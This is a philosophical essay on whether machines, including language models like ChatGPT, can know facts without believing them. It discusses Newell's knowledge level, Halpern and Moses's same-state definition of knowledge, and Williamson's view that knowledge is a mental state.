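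A better experiment would ask the same people whether ChatGPT knows that the garden is in Marrakesh, whether it believes this, and whether it thinks so on some level. If most of them said yes to the first question and no to the other two, even after a reminder that people have beliefs while asleep, it would be hard to attribute their answers to different senses of "believe". They could still be mistaken about ChatGPT, since few of them would know much about what goes on inside it.

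## Definitions of machine knowledge that leave belief out

People like Nadia rarely explain what they mean when they say a machine knows something. Computer scientists have sometimes had to define the word, because they use it when designing machines and proving what they can do. Several of their definitions don't mention belief. If one of these is right, we could find out whether ChatGPT knows where the Majorelle Garden is without first settling whether it believes anything.

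### Knowledge as whatever explains behaviour

Engineers can describe a computer at the level of circuits, of bits, or of a program that handles symbols. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) proposed a further level above these. At this level a system has only goals, possible actions and knowledge, and it follows a single law, the principle of rationality, under which it selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Its knowledge is whatever we can ascribe to it so that its behaviour follows from this law.

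For example, a chess program might keep drawing games it should win because it does not know the rule about repeated positions. On Newell's account, saying that the program does not know the rule means that no amount of further processing by the program as it stands would lead it to avoid the draw. This describes what the program can do, not whether its memory lacks a particular sentence. Newell thought that no stored structure could be the knowledge itself, because a good player might act on any of an unlimited number of facts about a chess position.

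He accepted that such descriptions are often incomplete. In a story by Frank Stockton, a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, and she must signal one of the doors to her lover. We could list everything she knows and wants and still be unable to predict her choice.

Newell's "knowledge" does not have to be true. If a navigation program sends a driver towards a bridge that closed yesterday, Newell would ascribe to it the knowledge that the bridge is open, because that makes sense of its route. He wrote that AI treats all knowledge as "errorful", and that philosophers would say the field deals only in belief systems. He also noted that his view was close to Dennett's. That seems right, and it means Newell drops the word "belief" but keeps something very like an interpretationist's beliefs, so his definition is little help to anyone looking for knowledge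 without belief.

### The same-state definition

A stricter definition comes from the study of distributed systems, in which computers work together by sending each other messages. A computer that sends a packet of data over an unreliable network keeps a copy until it receives an acknowledgement. Engineers say that the computer then knows the packet has arrived and can safely delete the copy. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) wanted to make such remarks precise enough to use in proofs.

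They start with the set of all possible histories of the system, where a history is a complete account of one way things could go. At each moment in a history, each component has some internal state. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, give the simplest version of the definition. A component knows p if p holds whenever, in any possible history, the component has the internal state it has now. In symbols, with r for a history, t for a time and s(r, t) for the component's state:

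K p holds at (r, t) if and only if p holds at every possible (r′, t′) where s(r′, t′) = s(r, t)

Before the acknowledgement arrives, the sender is in the same state it would be in if the packet had been lost, so it does not know that the packet has arrived. Afterwards, its state includes the acknowledgement. If the other computer acknowledges only packets it has received, there is no possible history in which the sender is in that state and the packet is missing, so the sender now knows that the packet has arrived.

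It follows that only truths can be known:

1. Suppose the component knows p now.
2. By the definition, p holds at every possible moment at which the component is in its present state.
3. The present moment is one of these, because the actual history is one of the possible histories.
4. So p holds now.

Step 3 depends on the choice of histories. If an engineer leaves the actual history out of the set, the component can "know" something false.

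The definition doesn't require the component to represent p, have reasons for it or take it to be true. Halpern and Moses point out that a component can have this knowledge without being aware of it or computing anything. Fagin and colleagues call the notion "external". The component cannot use this knowledge to answer questions, but a designer can use it to reason about the component.

Researchers in robotics arrived at much the same idea. The usual view at the time was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this view with an approach based on "situated automata", machines considered together with their surroundings. *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) defines knowledge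 as a correlation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment, and the machine need not store any sentences.

This had a practical advantage, because a robot that had to derive facts from a database before every movement would be too slow. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling 1990) describes a program that derives the facts in advance and turns the result into a fast circuit. In one example, a location in the machine holds a lower limit on Fred's age. If that number is 18, and people can vote at 18 in every possible history, the location carries the information that Fred can vote, even if the machine contains no sentence about voting.

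### A sensor and a language model

Imagine a sensor in one of the garden's cactus beds. Its light should be on when the soil is dry and off when it is wet. Here are four histories:

| History | Soil | Light | Condition of the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dry | On | Working |
| B | Wet | Off | Working |
| C | Wet | On | Short circuit |
| D | Dry | Off | Flat battery |

Suppose A actually happens. If only A and B are possible, the light is on only when the soil is dry, so the sensor knows that the soil is dry. If C is also possible, the sensor knows only that either the soil is dry or there is a short circuit, even though it is working perfectly. Adding D instead of C would not change what the sensor knows when the light is on, because the light is off in D.

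Once a language model has finished training, its weights no longer change. Its state consists of those weights and its context, which is the text of the conversation so far. If someone asks the model where the Majorelle Garden is, does it know the answer?

The garden's location affected the weights only through the training data. If the garden were in Rabat, but someone had corrupted the data to put it in Marrakesh, the data could be identical to the model's actual training data, and training could produce identical weights. If such a history is possible, the model does not know that the garden is in Marrakesh. The same argument applies to nearly everything else the model seems to know about the world, since people could almost always have written the same text even if it were false. The model would still know what is in its context and whatever is true in every possible history, but very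 little else.

If we exclude histories with corrupted data, the model knows a great deal. It could have these weights only if the data put the garden in Marrakesh, and the data would have done so only if the garden was there. But the definition may now credit the model with too much knowledge. Suppose one accurate web page in the training data mentions that a café near the garden opened on a Tuesday, and that any other day would have made the weights slightly different. If no other possible history leads to exactly these weights, the model knows which day the café opened, even if no prompt or probe could recover it. It would also know where the garden is even if it always answered "Rabat". This definition is much less demanding than the one researchers use when they test for hidden knowledge, which at least requires that a probe can find the answer.

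### Knowing every consequence

A component that knows p also knows everything that follows from p, however hard it would be to work out, because whatever follows from p also holds whenever the component is in its present state. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience. For example, a phone that receives the product of two huge prime numbers knows which primes they are, because they are the same in every history in which it receives that product, even though much encryption relies on nobody being able to work them out.

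Mathematical truths hold in every history, so every component knows all of them, even those that no one has yet proved, as was once the case with Fermat's last theorem. Halpern and Moses note that even a component with only one possible state knows whatever is true throughout the system. The definition therefore attributes mathematical knowledge to inert objects such as bricks.

Newell's definition has a similar consequence, since he held that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. He defended this as an approximation. It works well for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add up a column of numbers, but badly for predicting what someone will know after a few minutes with a new set of axioms. When the approximation works badly, he thought, we should look at how the agent processes its information at the symbol level.

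The approximation leaves out a lot that matters for language models. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* separates programs whose knowledge changes from programs that only become more efficient. A model that reasons before it answers seems to belong in the second group. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the weights and the question determine everything the model writes, so its reasoning adds nothing to its knowledge of the world. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models recall many facts they could not recall directly. The same-state definition implies that if the models know those facts after reasoning, they already knew them before.

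A better defence, from Halpern and Moses, is that a generous definition is useful for proving that something is impossible. In their example, two generals will win only if they attack together, but they communicate by a messenger the enemy might capture. Each general wants confirmation that the last message arrived, but each confirmation needs confirming in turn. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Since this holds even for generals who know every consequence of their information, it also holds for real ones. Similarly, if a model's state carries no information about where the garden is, no prompt or probe can recover the location except by luck.

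For other purposes, Halpern and Moses accept that a definition of knowledge should reflect what a component can compute. In 1994 they and Moshe Vardi proposed that, roughly, an agent knows p if an algorithm available to the agent outputs "Yes" when given p. This avoids omniscience, but the algorithm can output "Yes" for something false, so the definition must also require that p is true. Without that requirement, it describes only what the agent would answer if asked, which looks rather like belief. Defining knowledge in terms closer to what a machine can actually do is hard without bringing back something like belief.

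### What machines know about their own knowledge

On the same-state definition, when a component does not know something, it also knows that it does not know it. If it does not know p, then p is false at some possible moment when it is in its present state. It therefore fails to know p at every possible moment when it is in that state, which means that it knows that it does not know p. This property is called negative introspection. People are often unaware of their own ignorance, and *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) describes negative introspection as the most debatable of the standard axioms.

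Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson considered how to model a more realistic knower in "Representing the Knowledge of Turing Machines" (1994). A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed program and unlimited memory. Alexander's *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) gives a simple definition of such a machine's knowledge as whatever it would list if asked for everything it knows. This definition does not mention belief either.

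A machine of this kind cannot always know what it does not know. Suppose that everything on its list is true, and that the arithmetical sentences on the list are exactly those that follow from the standard axioms. If the machine always knew when it did not know a sentence, it would eventually print "I do not know this" about every arithmetical sentence missing from the list. We could then find out whether any arithmetical sentence follows from the axioms by waiting to see whether the machine printed the sentence itself or printed that it did not know it. But results from the 1930s by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing imply that no program can settle this for every sentence. So there are some sentences that the machine does not know, without knowing that it does not know them.

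Williamson (2016), in *Some computational constraints in epistemic logic*, describes the general situation of an agent theorising about a world that contains its own theorising. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) discusses another limit that arises in this situation. William Reinhardt proved that a machine cannot know arithmetic, know its own program and also know that everything it knows is true. The contradiction disappears if everything the machine knows is true but the machine does not know this.

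### The thermostat objection

Some definitions of machine knowledge allow a thing to know a fact without having any beliefs. Under these definitions, a sensor in a cactus bed knows that the soil is dry, if we ignore short circuits. A thermostat knows that the room is cold, and a tree whose rings match its age knows how old it is. McCarthy, by contrast, was willing to say that thermostats had beliefs. Critics of these definitions object that knowledge cannot be this easy to have.

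Defenders can reply that they never meant to capture the ordinary meaning of "know". Halpern and Moses say that no single account of a processor's knowledge is correct, and that different accounts suit different applications. Fagin and colleagues deliberately apply their definition to sensors. Rosenschein and Kaelbling often write that a location "has the information" that p, which sounds much less odd than "knows" when said of a thermostat. Newell's definition at least excludes the tree, unless we can find goals that the tree uses information about its age to pursue.

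This is a good reply for the engineers, but it makes their definitions less useful to Radford. The entailment thesis is about knowledge in the ordinary sense, and a technical notion that applies to tree rings cannot refute it. A defender of the thesis can say that the sensor only indicates dry soil, while the gardener who reads it knows that the soil is dry. Williamson, who regards knowledge as a state of mind, would also require more than a correlation. The definition might still state a necessary condition for a model's knowledge, and we could add that the model must be able to use the information in what it does. But then we would have to ask whether a model that meets the added condition also has beliefs.

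Halpern and Moses bring belief back when they generalise their definition. In the general version, each processor has a set of facts that it "believes", where believing a fact means only that the fact is in the set. The set depends only on the processor's own history. These beliefs count as knowledge if none of them is ever false in any possible history.

### Who chooses the histories

An observer can change what the sensor knows, without touching it, by including or excluding a possible short circuit that never happens. The observer also decides what counts as the sensor's state. Halpern and Moses allow a component's state to be its whole history, the contents of its memory or just its place in the program. A chatbot knows what the user has just typed if its state includes the conversation so far, but not if its state is only its weights.

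Fagin and colleagues use two robots, Alice and Bob, to show how easily a hidden assumption can affect the result. Alice cannot tell whether p is true, but she knows two things about Bob: if p is true, he knows it, and if p is false, he does not know that. This looks impossible. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice "I don't know p", and she would work out that p was false, although neither had any information about it beforehand. So p must be true, and Alice should be able to work that out too.

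But suppose p is "the line between us is working", and Alice has sent Bob the message "Hello". If the line works, Bob has the message and knows that it works. If it is down, he cannot tell whether she sent anything. Alice is therefore in the state that seemed impossible. The argument assumed that Bob's message would get through whether or not p was true.

Fagin and colleagues conclude that anyone analysing a system in terms of knowledge must pay attention to such assumptions. The choice of histories need not be arbitrary, because engineers can measure how often a type of sensor short-circuits. Philosophers face a similar choice with people, since on Lewis's theory what someone knows depends on which possibilities are relevant.

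We could partly avoid the choice by requiring only that p hold in most histories. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's report describes a probabilistic version of situated automata along these lines, but such knowledge could be false. Such knowledge is also harder to combine. For example, the sensor's light might make it very likely that the soil is dry, while the light together with a rain gauge reading makes it unlikely.

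Choosing which histories to consider is harder for a language model than for a sensor. Real training data contains mistakes, so excluding every history with bad data would exclude the actual one, and the model might then "know" things that are false. A more sensible choice is to exclude errors only where the data is reliable. Many independent sources give the location of the Majorelle Garden, so a history in which they are all wrong is far-fetched. A single careless web page about a minor footballer's birthday could easily have been wrong, even if it happens to be right. On this choice, the model knows where the garden is but not the footballer's birthday. I find these verdicts plausible, but they depend on a judgement about how reliable the sources are, which the same-state definition does not provide.

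## Knowledge as a mental state that cannot be analysed

The engineers' definitions leave belief out by treating knowledge as a match between the state of a machine and the state of the world. Timothy Williamson's account of knowledge also does without belief, but it is much more demanding. Williamson (2000) argues in *A State of Mind*, the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, that knowing is a state of mind, as believing and hoping are, and that it cannot be analysed into simpler conditions.

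Unlike Radford, Williamson accepts the entailment thesis, that whoever knows something also believes it. He only denies that knowing is believing plus something else.

### Forerunners at Oxford

John Cook Wilson, professor of logic at Oxford from 1889 to 1915, refused to define knowledge and explained other kinds of thinking by their relation to knowing. His pupil H. A. Prichard also took knowing to be a mental state. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) recalls reading Cook Wilson as a student and finding him eccentric and dogmatic. Williamson credits him with no direct influence.

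Prichard thought that people can always tell whether they know something or merely believe it. Williamson disagrees. A citizen who has not yet heard of Abraham Lincoln's death still thinks he knows that Lincoln is president. He no longer knows it, because it is no longer true, but he cannot tell that anything has changed.

Prichard also thought that knowing *excludes* believing. Williamson replies with an argument about what we learn from other people. Suppose a guide tells Nadia that the Majorelle Garden is open today, and it is. Nadia can come to know this if the guide knows it, but not if the guide is only guessing. On Prichard's view, Nadia believes that the garden is open if the guide is guessing but not if the guide knows. That is very implausible, since she hears the same words and trusts them equally in both cases.

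Williamson takes Radford's unconfident examinee more seriously, granting that it is not an obvious misuse of English to say that she knows the date without believing it. But she would hardly rely on the date when deciding what to do, so he thinks it is unclear whether she believes it and equally unclear whether she knows it. He therefore sees no clear counterexample to the entailment thesis. Even a clear counterexample would not refute his account of knowledge, because the account does not mention belief.

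### The record of failed definitions

One way to deal with the stopped clock is to say that a justified true belief counts as knowledge only if it does not rest on a false assumption, such as that the clock is working. But suppose a driver looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. The driver's belief that it is a barn seems to rest on no false assumption, yet many people deny that the driver knows it is one. Philosophers have proposed further conditions, and these have met counterexamples too. Williamson calls this a degenerating research programme and compares it to the equally unsuccessful attempts to define "cause" and "mean".

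He adds that even idle curiosity is a desire to know. If knowledge had a definition complicated enough to survive the counterexamples, it would be odd for people to care so much about meeting it, since it would be a long list of conditions that philosophers had devised to handle cases such as the stopped clock and the fake barns.

Williamson argues that truth and belief can be necessary for knowledge without being parts of a definition of it. He compares knowledge to colour. Everything red is coloured, but the only condition we could add to being coloured to get being red is being red itself.

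This shows that we have no good reason to expect a definition, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Lacking a definition also wouldn't make knowledge special, since Williamson thinks that most philosophically interesting concepts lack one. He accepts that someone could agree that "know" has no definition and still hold that justified belief is what matters in epistemology, so his case for putting knowledge first needs other arguments.

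### Seeing that, remembering that, knowing that

Williamson's positive account begins with factive states, such as seeing that it is raining or remembering that it rained yesterday. A person can see that it is raining only if it is raining, and can remember that it rained only if it did. He proposes that knowing is the most general factive state, the one a person is in whenever they are in any factive state. Just as a thing is coloured by being red, green or some other colour, a person knows something by seeing it, remembering it or being in some other factive state, which may not have a name.

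He states the proposal as three principles about a class of verbs, in which φ stands for any verb in the class:

1. If S φs that p, then p is true.
2. "Know" is in the class.
3. If S φs that p, then S knows that p.

The second and third principles are enough to single out knowledge. Suppose that another verb, "schnow", also satisfied them. Then anyone who knows that p schnows that p, because "know" is in the class, and anyone who schnows that p knows that p, because "schnow" is in the class. So the two verbs apply in the same cases.

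A verb in the class must describe a state rather than a process, which rules out "forget". It must also describe an attitude to a proposition that the person grasps. Someone who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing chess, but can't see *that* she is playing chess. Finally, the verb's meaning must not be built up from the meanings of simpler expressions. Otherwise "believes truly" would be in the class, and the third principle would imply that every true belief is knowledge. But someone who thinks "know" is shorthand for a longer definition will deny that it meets this condition. The account therefore describes how knowledge fits into the class if knowledge is simple, but doesn't independently prove that it is.

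Seeing also threatens the link between knowledge and belief. Suppose a man is looking at real rain but has strong evidence that he is hallucinating, so he does not believe that it is raining. On Williamson's account, if he sees that it is raining, he knows that it is raining, so he knows it without believing it. Williamson replies that the man sees the rain but does not see that it is raining, because he does not know that what he sees is rain. This reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thought that the man did know.

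*Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State...?* (2021) distinguishes this line of attack from attempts to find a factive state that does not involve knowing. *Non-Accidentally Factive Mental States* (2016) proposes such a state, after rejecting earlier candidates from Ernest Sosa and Baron Reed. If the proposal is right, knowing is not the most general factive state, but it could still be a mental state.

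### Recombining two cases

In the third chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson argues that knowing is not a combination of a condition inside the person and a condition in their surroundings. If it were, combining the inside of one case of knowledge with the surroundings of another would always give us a third case of knowledge, because both conditions would still hold.

In his example, Smith and Jones both correctly tell a listener that an election was rigged. The listener trusts only one of them, and only one is trustworthy.

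| Case | The listener trusts | Who is trustworthy | Does the listener know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smith | Smith | Yes |
| B | Jones | Jones | Yes |
| C: inside of A, surroundings of B | Smith | Jones | No |

The listener in case C still believes that the election was rigged, and the belief is still true. But the person the listener trusts is no longer the person who deserves trust. Whether the two match depends on both the listener and the surroundings.

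The recombination argument works well against the view that knowledge is an inner state plus some luck in the surroundings, but less well against definitions that already include a link between the inner state and the surroundings. For example, "true belief that comes from a trustworthy source" gives the right answer in all three cases, and the argument does not rule it out. Williamson has to rely on the record of failed attempts to define knowledge to reject such definitions.

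### What knowledge explains

A burglar ransacks a house all night, although the owners might come back at any moment. Williamson suggests that he stays so long because he knows there is a diamond in the house. A true belief that there is one would explain his persistence less well. He might have that belief only because someone told him the diamond was under the bed, when it is really in a drawer. He would then probably give up and leave after finding nothing under the bed.

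To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 burglars enter houses with true beliefs about diamonds, and that 60 of them know. If 90% of those who know stay all night, but only 30% of the others do, then 66 of the 100 stay. The chance that a burglar stays is therefore 66% given that he has a true belief, and 90% given that he knows.

But mere true belief is a weak rival to knowledge as an explanation of the burglar's persistence. Suppose another burglar has excellent evidence that there is a diamond in the house and is completely convinced of it, but the owner took the diamond to a bank that afternoon. He doesn't know that there is a diamond in the house, because there isn't one, but he will search at least as long as the burglar who knows, and may well search longer because he will never find it. So firm, well-supported belief seems to explain persistence as well as knowledge does.

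Williamson could reply that, besides persistence, knowledge also helps to explain why a burglar leaves with a diamond. A critic can explain the same thing by citing a belief that is firm, well supported, true and free of false assumptions. But this nearly describes knowledge, and "he knew" is a simpler explanation.

Williamson came to see the importance of knowledge partly through a more technical question, what it is to discriminate between two things. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that they differ in length. Reasonable belief is not enough, because a careful person who looks at two rods in misleading light might reasonably believe that they differ in length when they are the same, and nobody can discriminate rods of the same length by length.

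### Support from psychology

Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, notes that psychologists who study how we attribute mental states count knowledge as one, while most recent philosophers do not. Nagel traces the disagreement to different views of how the concepts of knowledge and belief are related. A philosopher who thinks of knowledge as belief plus truth and other conditions regards only the belief as mental. Nagel argues that the concept of knowledge comes first, and that recognising beliefs somehow depends on having it.

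The evidence that children and other primates recognise knowledge before belief supports this view. Williamson also cites a 2019 experiment by Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean. Rhesus macaques watched a person see a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while something blocked the person's view, either the fruit moved out of the box and straight back in, or the box opened and closed with the fruit still inside. The monkeys looked longer when the person reached for the wrong box, which suggests surprise, but only if the fruit had not moved.

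In both versions the person would have had the same true belief about where the fruit was. Williamson infers that the monkeys were tracking knowledge, which the person lost when the fruit moved unseen. He thinks they in effect responded correctly to a Gettier case. The experimenters concluded, more cautiously, that monkeys track a relation of "awareness". The monkeys may just register whether someone saw the fruit's latest movement, which would also explain the result.

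Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, objects that Nagel used the developmental evidence selectively, and that other findings give a more complicated picture of how children come to recognise knowledge and belief. Butterfill still thinks Nagel may be right that knowledge is a mental state, and suggests defending the claim by comparing knowledge with intention. Knowledge and intention play interlocking roles in planning, which may explain why neither reduces to belief, desire or a combination of them. This strategy seems better because it concerns what knowledge does rather than the order in which children learn about knowledge and belief.

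In *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, Bricker draws a stronger conclusion from the psychology, arguing that if the brain sometimes treats knowledge like a mental state, then knowledge sometimes is one. But our natural ways of classifying things can be wrong. When Liu, Wen and Ren interviewed him for *Foundations and Extensions of Logic* (2026), Williamson gave the example of people expecting an object whirled in a circle to keep curving after they let go of it. He accepts that the psychological evidence does not settle what knowledge is, but thinks it gives his view an advantage.

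### Whether a mental state can depend on distant events

Lincoln died at 7:22 in the morning. If knowing is a mental state, at that moment millions of people stopped being in the mental state of knowing that he was president, though nothing had yet changed in their heads. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

Williamson's defence begins from a view many philosophers already hold, that what people think depends partly on the world around them. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. People there who say "water" are thinking about their liquid, not ours, even if everything inside them is the same as in us. Williamson argues that if the world helps to settle what people think, it can also help to settle whether they know it or merely believe it.

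Elizabeth Fricker replied in *Is knowing a state of mind?* (2009) that we can accept the first claim without the second. Bricker, in *Knowledge as a (non-factive) mental state*, uses a comparison from Martin Smith to show how much more Williamson is asking us to accept. A traveller who moved to Putnam's planet would come to have thoughts about the other liquid only gradually, and only by dealing with it. If someone secretly swapped the banana in front of you, what you meant by "that banana" would change at once, but you would be looking at the new banana. On Williamson's view, Lincoln's death changed people's mental states instantly and from far away, and changes like this happen all the time.

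Bricker also sees a problem for the burglar argument. A type of mental state should make a difference to what people do. If the diamond disappears while the burglar is on his way to the house, he stops knowing that it is there, but he does not walk any differently. This makes it doubtful that knowledge, rather than something inside the burglar, causes his behaviour from one moment to the next. Knowledge could still help explain his search over a whole night, since the world then has time to affect it.

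Another objection is that people can surely tell what is in their own minds, but can't always tell whether they know something. Williamson convincingly replies that people can also be wrong about what they hope, and hope is clearly a mental state. For example, someone may sincerely think they don't care who wins a match, then realise from their disappointment that they had been hoping one side would win.

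### Whether knowledge has to be true

Factivity seems to cause the trouble over Lincoln, and some philosophers have proposed dropping it. Bricker cites experiments in which many people, including academics outside philosophy, said that someone knew something false, even when the researchers controlled for loose talk. If these people are right, knowing is not a factive state, so it cannot be the most general one. But speakers' answers are no more reliable here than they were about whether Kate believed the date. Williamson points out that "I knew that he was guilty and you knew that he was innocent" is a contradiction, but the same sentence with "guessed" in place of "knew" is not.

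Bricker examines whether allowing non-factive knowledge would make the mental-state view easier to accept, without defending the idea. Knowledge might then require only being close to the truth, representing things well enough, or having society's approval. Bricker finds that none of these changes helps much, because knowledge depends on the world in other ways. For example, whether someone knows the time from a clock depends on whether the clock has stopped, which is as much outside the person's head as the time itself. If knowledge depended on what experts accept, a vote at a distant conference could end it as suddenly as Lincoln's death did.

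### Whether belief is still part of knowledge

Someone could accept all of Williamson's arguments against definitions and still think that every case of knowing contains a belief. In the same way, every kick contains a movement of the leg, even if nobody can say exactly what makes a movement a kick. In the Lincoln case, the citizen's belief remained when his knowledge ended, which suggests that the belief had been part of his knowledge all along.

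Williamson compares knowledge with colour to discourage the idea that belief is a part of knowledge. Being red is not made up of being coloured plus something else. But the comparison shows only that knowledge *could* lack parts, and I don't think anything in his arguments rules out belief as a part. This matters for machines because, if knowing that p always contains a belief that p, researchers looking for the knowledge would also have to find the belief.

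### What the view requires of a language model

Williamson's view sets a higher standard for knowledge than the engineers' definitions do. The state of the sensor in the cactus bed correlates with dry soil, but the sensor does not know that the soil is dry because it does not grasp that proposition. ChatGPT can know where the Majorelle Garden is only if it has mental states, and calling knowledge basic does not show that ChatGPT has any.

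In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson allowed that robots with artificial intelligence might know things. In the interview with Liu and colleagues, he finds it difficult to attribute mental states to current AI, but for what he calls an incidental reason. Thoughts are typically about things in the outside world, and he thinks they come to be about those things through interaction with them. A system that only receives text depends too heavily on the people who wrote the text. A robot that moved around and sensed objects would be a much clearer case of something with mental states, and he does not think being made of circuits rather than flesh would matter much.

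This worry is reasonable for text-only models, but the standard it sets may be too strict. Many people who have never been to Marrakesh know where the garden is only from reading. They can think about the city because they picked up its name from others who had dealings with it, and a model's training text contains the same name. Williamson could reply that human readers have seen other cities and gardens, which gives them some contact with the world to build on. That reply is weaker for models that take in images or operate other software.

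If a model does have mental states, then on this view we could look for its knowledge by starting with the ways it might know something, such as retaining it from reliable text or reading it in an image. We would not have to identify a belief first and then check whether it was true and justified. The recombination argument also suggests that a probe alone can't show whether a model knows something, because it reads only the inside of the model. Whether the model learned the garden's location from a trustworthy source depends on its training data.

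The burglar case suggests also testing whether an answer survives setbacks. Llama did badly on this in experiments by Simhi and colleagues, where a change of prompt changed its answer about Greenland from polar bear to Arctic fox. One lapse does not prove ignorance, since people who know something can still get it wrong when flustered, but frequent lapses would count against knowledge.

### The "knowledge bank" is not Williamson's

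Fierro and colleagues attribute a different view to Williamson. On their definition, a language model knows p if and only if it "includes p in its knowledge bank". They compare the bank to a box from which known propositions can be extracted, and consider whether it is a separate component of the model or the whole model. If it is the whole model, the model knows whatever it outputs.

The definition conflicts with the most basic part of Williamson's account, that only truths can be known. A bank can contain falsehoods, so by this definition a model that had stored that the Majorelle Garden is in Rabat would "know" that it is. Fierro and colleagues accept this, because they take Williamson to hold that truth is relative to the knower, and in their logical appendix they drop the rule that whatever is known is true. But after Lincoln's death, it was false even for people who had not heard about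 it that he was still president, so they did not know that he was.

A bank is also entirely inside the model, whereas Williamson thinks that knowing depends on the world as well. If the garden closed permanently tonight, a model with "the garden is open" in its bank would stop knowing this, even though the bank had not changed. Fierro and colleagues say they know of nobody who has identified knowledge components in language models. On Williamson's view, finding one would show at most where a model stores information.

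Finally, the "if and only if" makes the bank a definition of knowledge, and Williamson says we should stop looking for one. Fierro and colleagues come much closer to his view in a footnote, where they explain belief as an attempt at knowing.

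## Defining belief from knowledge, and what this settles about models

If believing is an attempt at knowing, then we should explain belief in terms of knowledge, just as we explain trying to open a door in terms of opening one. Williamson and others have developed this idea in several ways. Even on this approach, anyone who accepts the entailment thesis, that knowledge entails belief, must conclude that if ChatGPT knows where the Majorelle Garden is, it also has a belief about where it is. They can't settle that ChatGPT knows this and leave open whether it believes it.

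### Treating something as if one knew it

In 2000 Williamson considered several ways of explaining belief through knowledge. On the simplest, believing something is either knowing it or "opining" it, where opining covers every belief that falls short of knowledge. He rejected this because nobody can say what opining is without mentioning belief. A superstition and a sensible judgement based on a stopped clock have little in common except that both are beliefs and neither is knowledge.

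Perhaps, then, to believe something is to have an attitude to it that you can't tell apart from knowing. This fits the traveller whose misprinted guidebook puts the garden in Casablanca, since he can't tell that he doesn't know. But a simple animal with no concept of knowledge can't tell that its desire for there to be food nearby isn't knowledge, so the proposal wrongly counts the desire as a belief. The same would apply to a language model without the concept. The proposal also implies that someone who takes a leap of faith, aware that she doesn't know that God exists, does not believe it.

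Williamson settled on a looser idea, that to believe something is roughly to treat it as if one knew it. A believer doesn't need the concept of knowledge to do this. A dog that has seen its bowl being filled knows there is food in it and goes to the bowl. If the dog goes just as readily on a day when the bowl is empty, it is treating a falsehood the way it treats things it knows. The traveller likewise heads for Casablanca as he would if he knew the garden was there. Williamson describes belief without knowledge as "a kind of botched knowing".

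### Relying on something in reasoning

Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes outright belief in a proposition as a disposition to rely on it, mainly by using it as a premise in deciding what to do. This reasoning need not be in words, so small children and animals can do it.

Relying on something is different from thinking it very probable. Williamson's example is Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She is 99.99% confident that her ticket will lose and would bet accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will. Then it wins. Lottie was not mistaken, since the chance of losing really was 0.9999. If she had believed that the ticket would lose, she would have been mistaken. So despite her high credence, she didn't believe that it would lose, and relied only on the premise that it very probably would.

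Even complete confidence is not enough. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times, and she assigns a probability of 1 to it landing tails at least once. But she can't rule out an endless run of heads, because every particular sequence has a probability of 0, and one of them must come up.

We could apply this test to a language model by looking at how it uses a proposition. An agent planning a trip might book a hotel in Marrakesh without checking where the garden is, or it might look up the address first. Booking without checking is better evidence of outright belief than assigning a high probability to the word "Marrakesh".

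One such booking would not show that the model believes the proposition, though. Engineers rely on Newton's mechanics because it is close enough for their purposes, but they know it is strictly false, and Williamson denies that they believe it. Similarly, if a user asks a model to suppose that the garden is in Rabat, the model may plan a whole day there. Before concluding that a model believes a proposition, we would want to see it rely on that proposition across many tasks without being told to, and correct a user who assumed otherwise.

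Williamson thinks his account supports the entailment thesis, since anyone who knows something is disposed to treat it as if they knew it. This claim isn't trivial, because he explains treating something as if you knew it as treating it the way people *treat* what they know. Kate, who panics in her history exam, may know the date without treating it that way. In 2000 Williamson accepted that someone could know something while in a sense treating it as if they did not.

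### Faculties for producing knowledge

Another approach, in Williamson's *Knowledge First* (2014), describes beliefs as products of cognitive faculties whose function is to produce knowledge. On this view, knowing is to believing as doing is to trying. A true belief that isn't knowledge is like becoming rich by accident after a scheme for getting rich has failed, because the person has what they wanted but didn't succeed in what they tried to do. A false belief is a plain failure.

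In *The aim of belief and the aim of science*, Bird (2019) develops a similar idea through biology. A thermostat carries information about temperature but can use it only to switch the heating on or off. More complex creatures combine information from their senses and memory and use it for many purposes. Bird calls the systems that supply this information cognitive systems and holds that their function is to produce true beliefs.

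But a system can produce the right result without working properly. In Bird's example, an electrician's heart stops, she falls on some live cables, and the current makes her heart pump blood, but the heart is still malfunctioning. Likewise, Bird thinks that a properly working cognitive system in a suitable environment produces knowledge, not just beliefs that are true by luck. The traveller's false belief about Casablanca shows that something has gone wrong, though the fault lies with the guidebook rather than his mind.

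This account doesn't require the believer to have the concept of knowledge either, but it does require a system with the right function. Bird allows that science as an institution knows things, so the system need not be an animal. A language model combines information from its prompt with information stored in its weights, which makes it more like Bird's cognitive systems than a thermostat is, but its function is harder to identify. Pretraining rewards predicting text, including false text, and human rankings may reward answers that please people. A false answer could be a success if the model's functions are to predict text and please people, but it would be a failure if training gave the model the function of answering truthfully.

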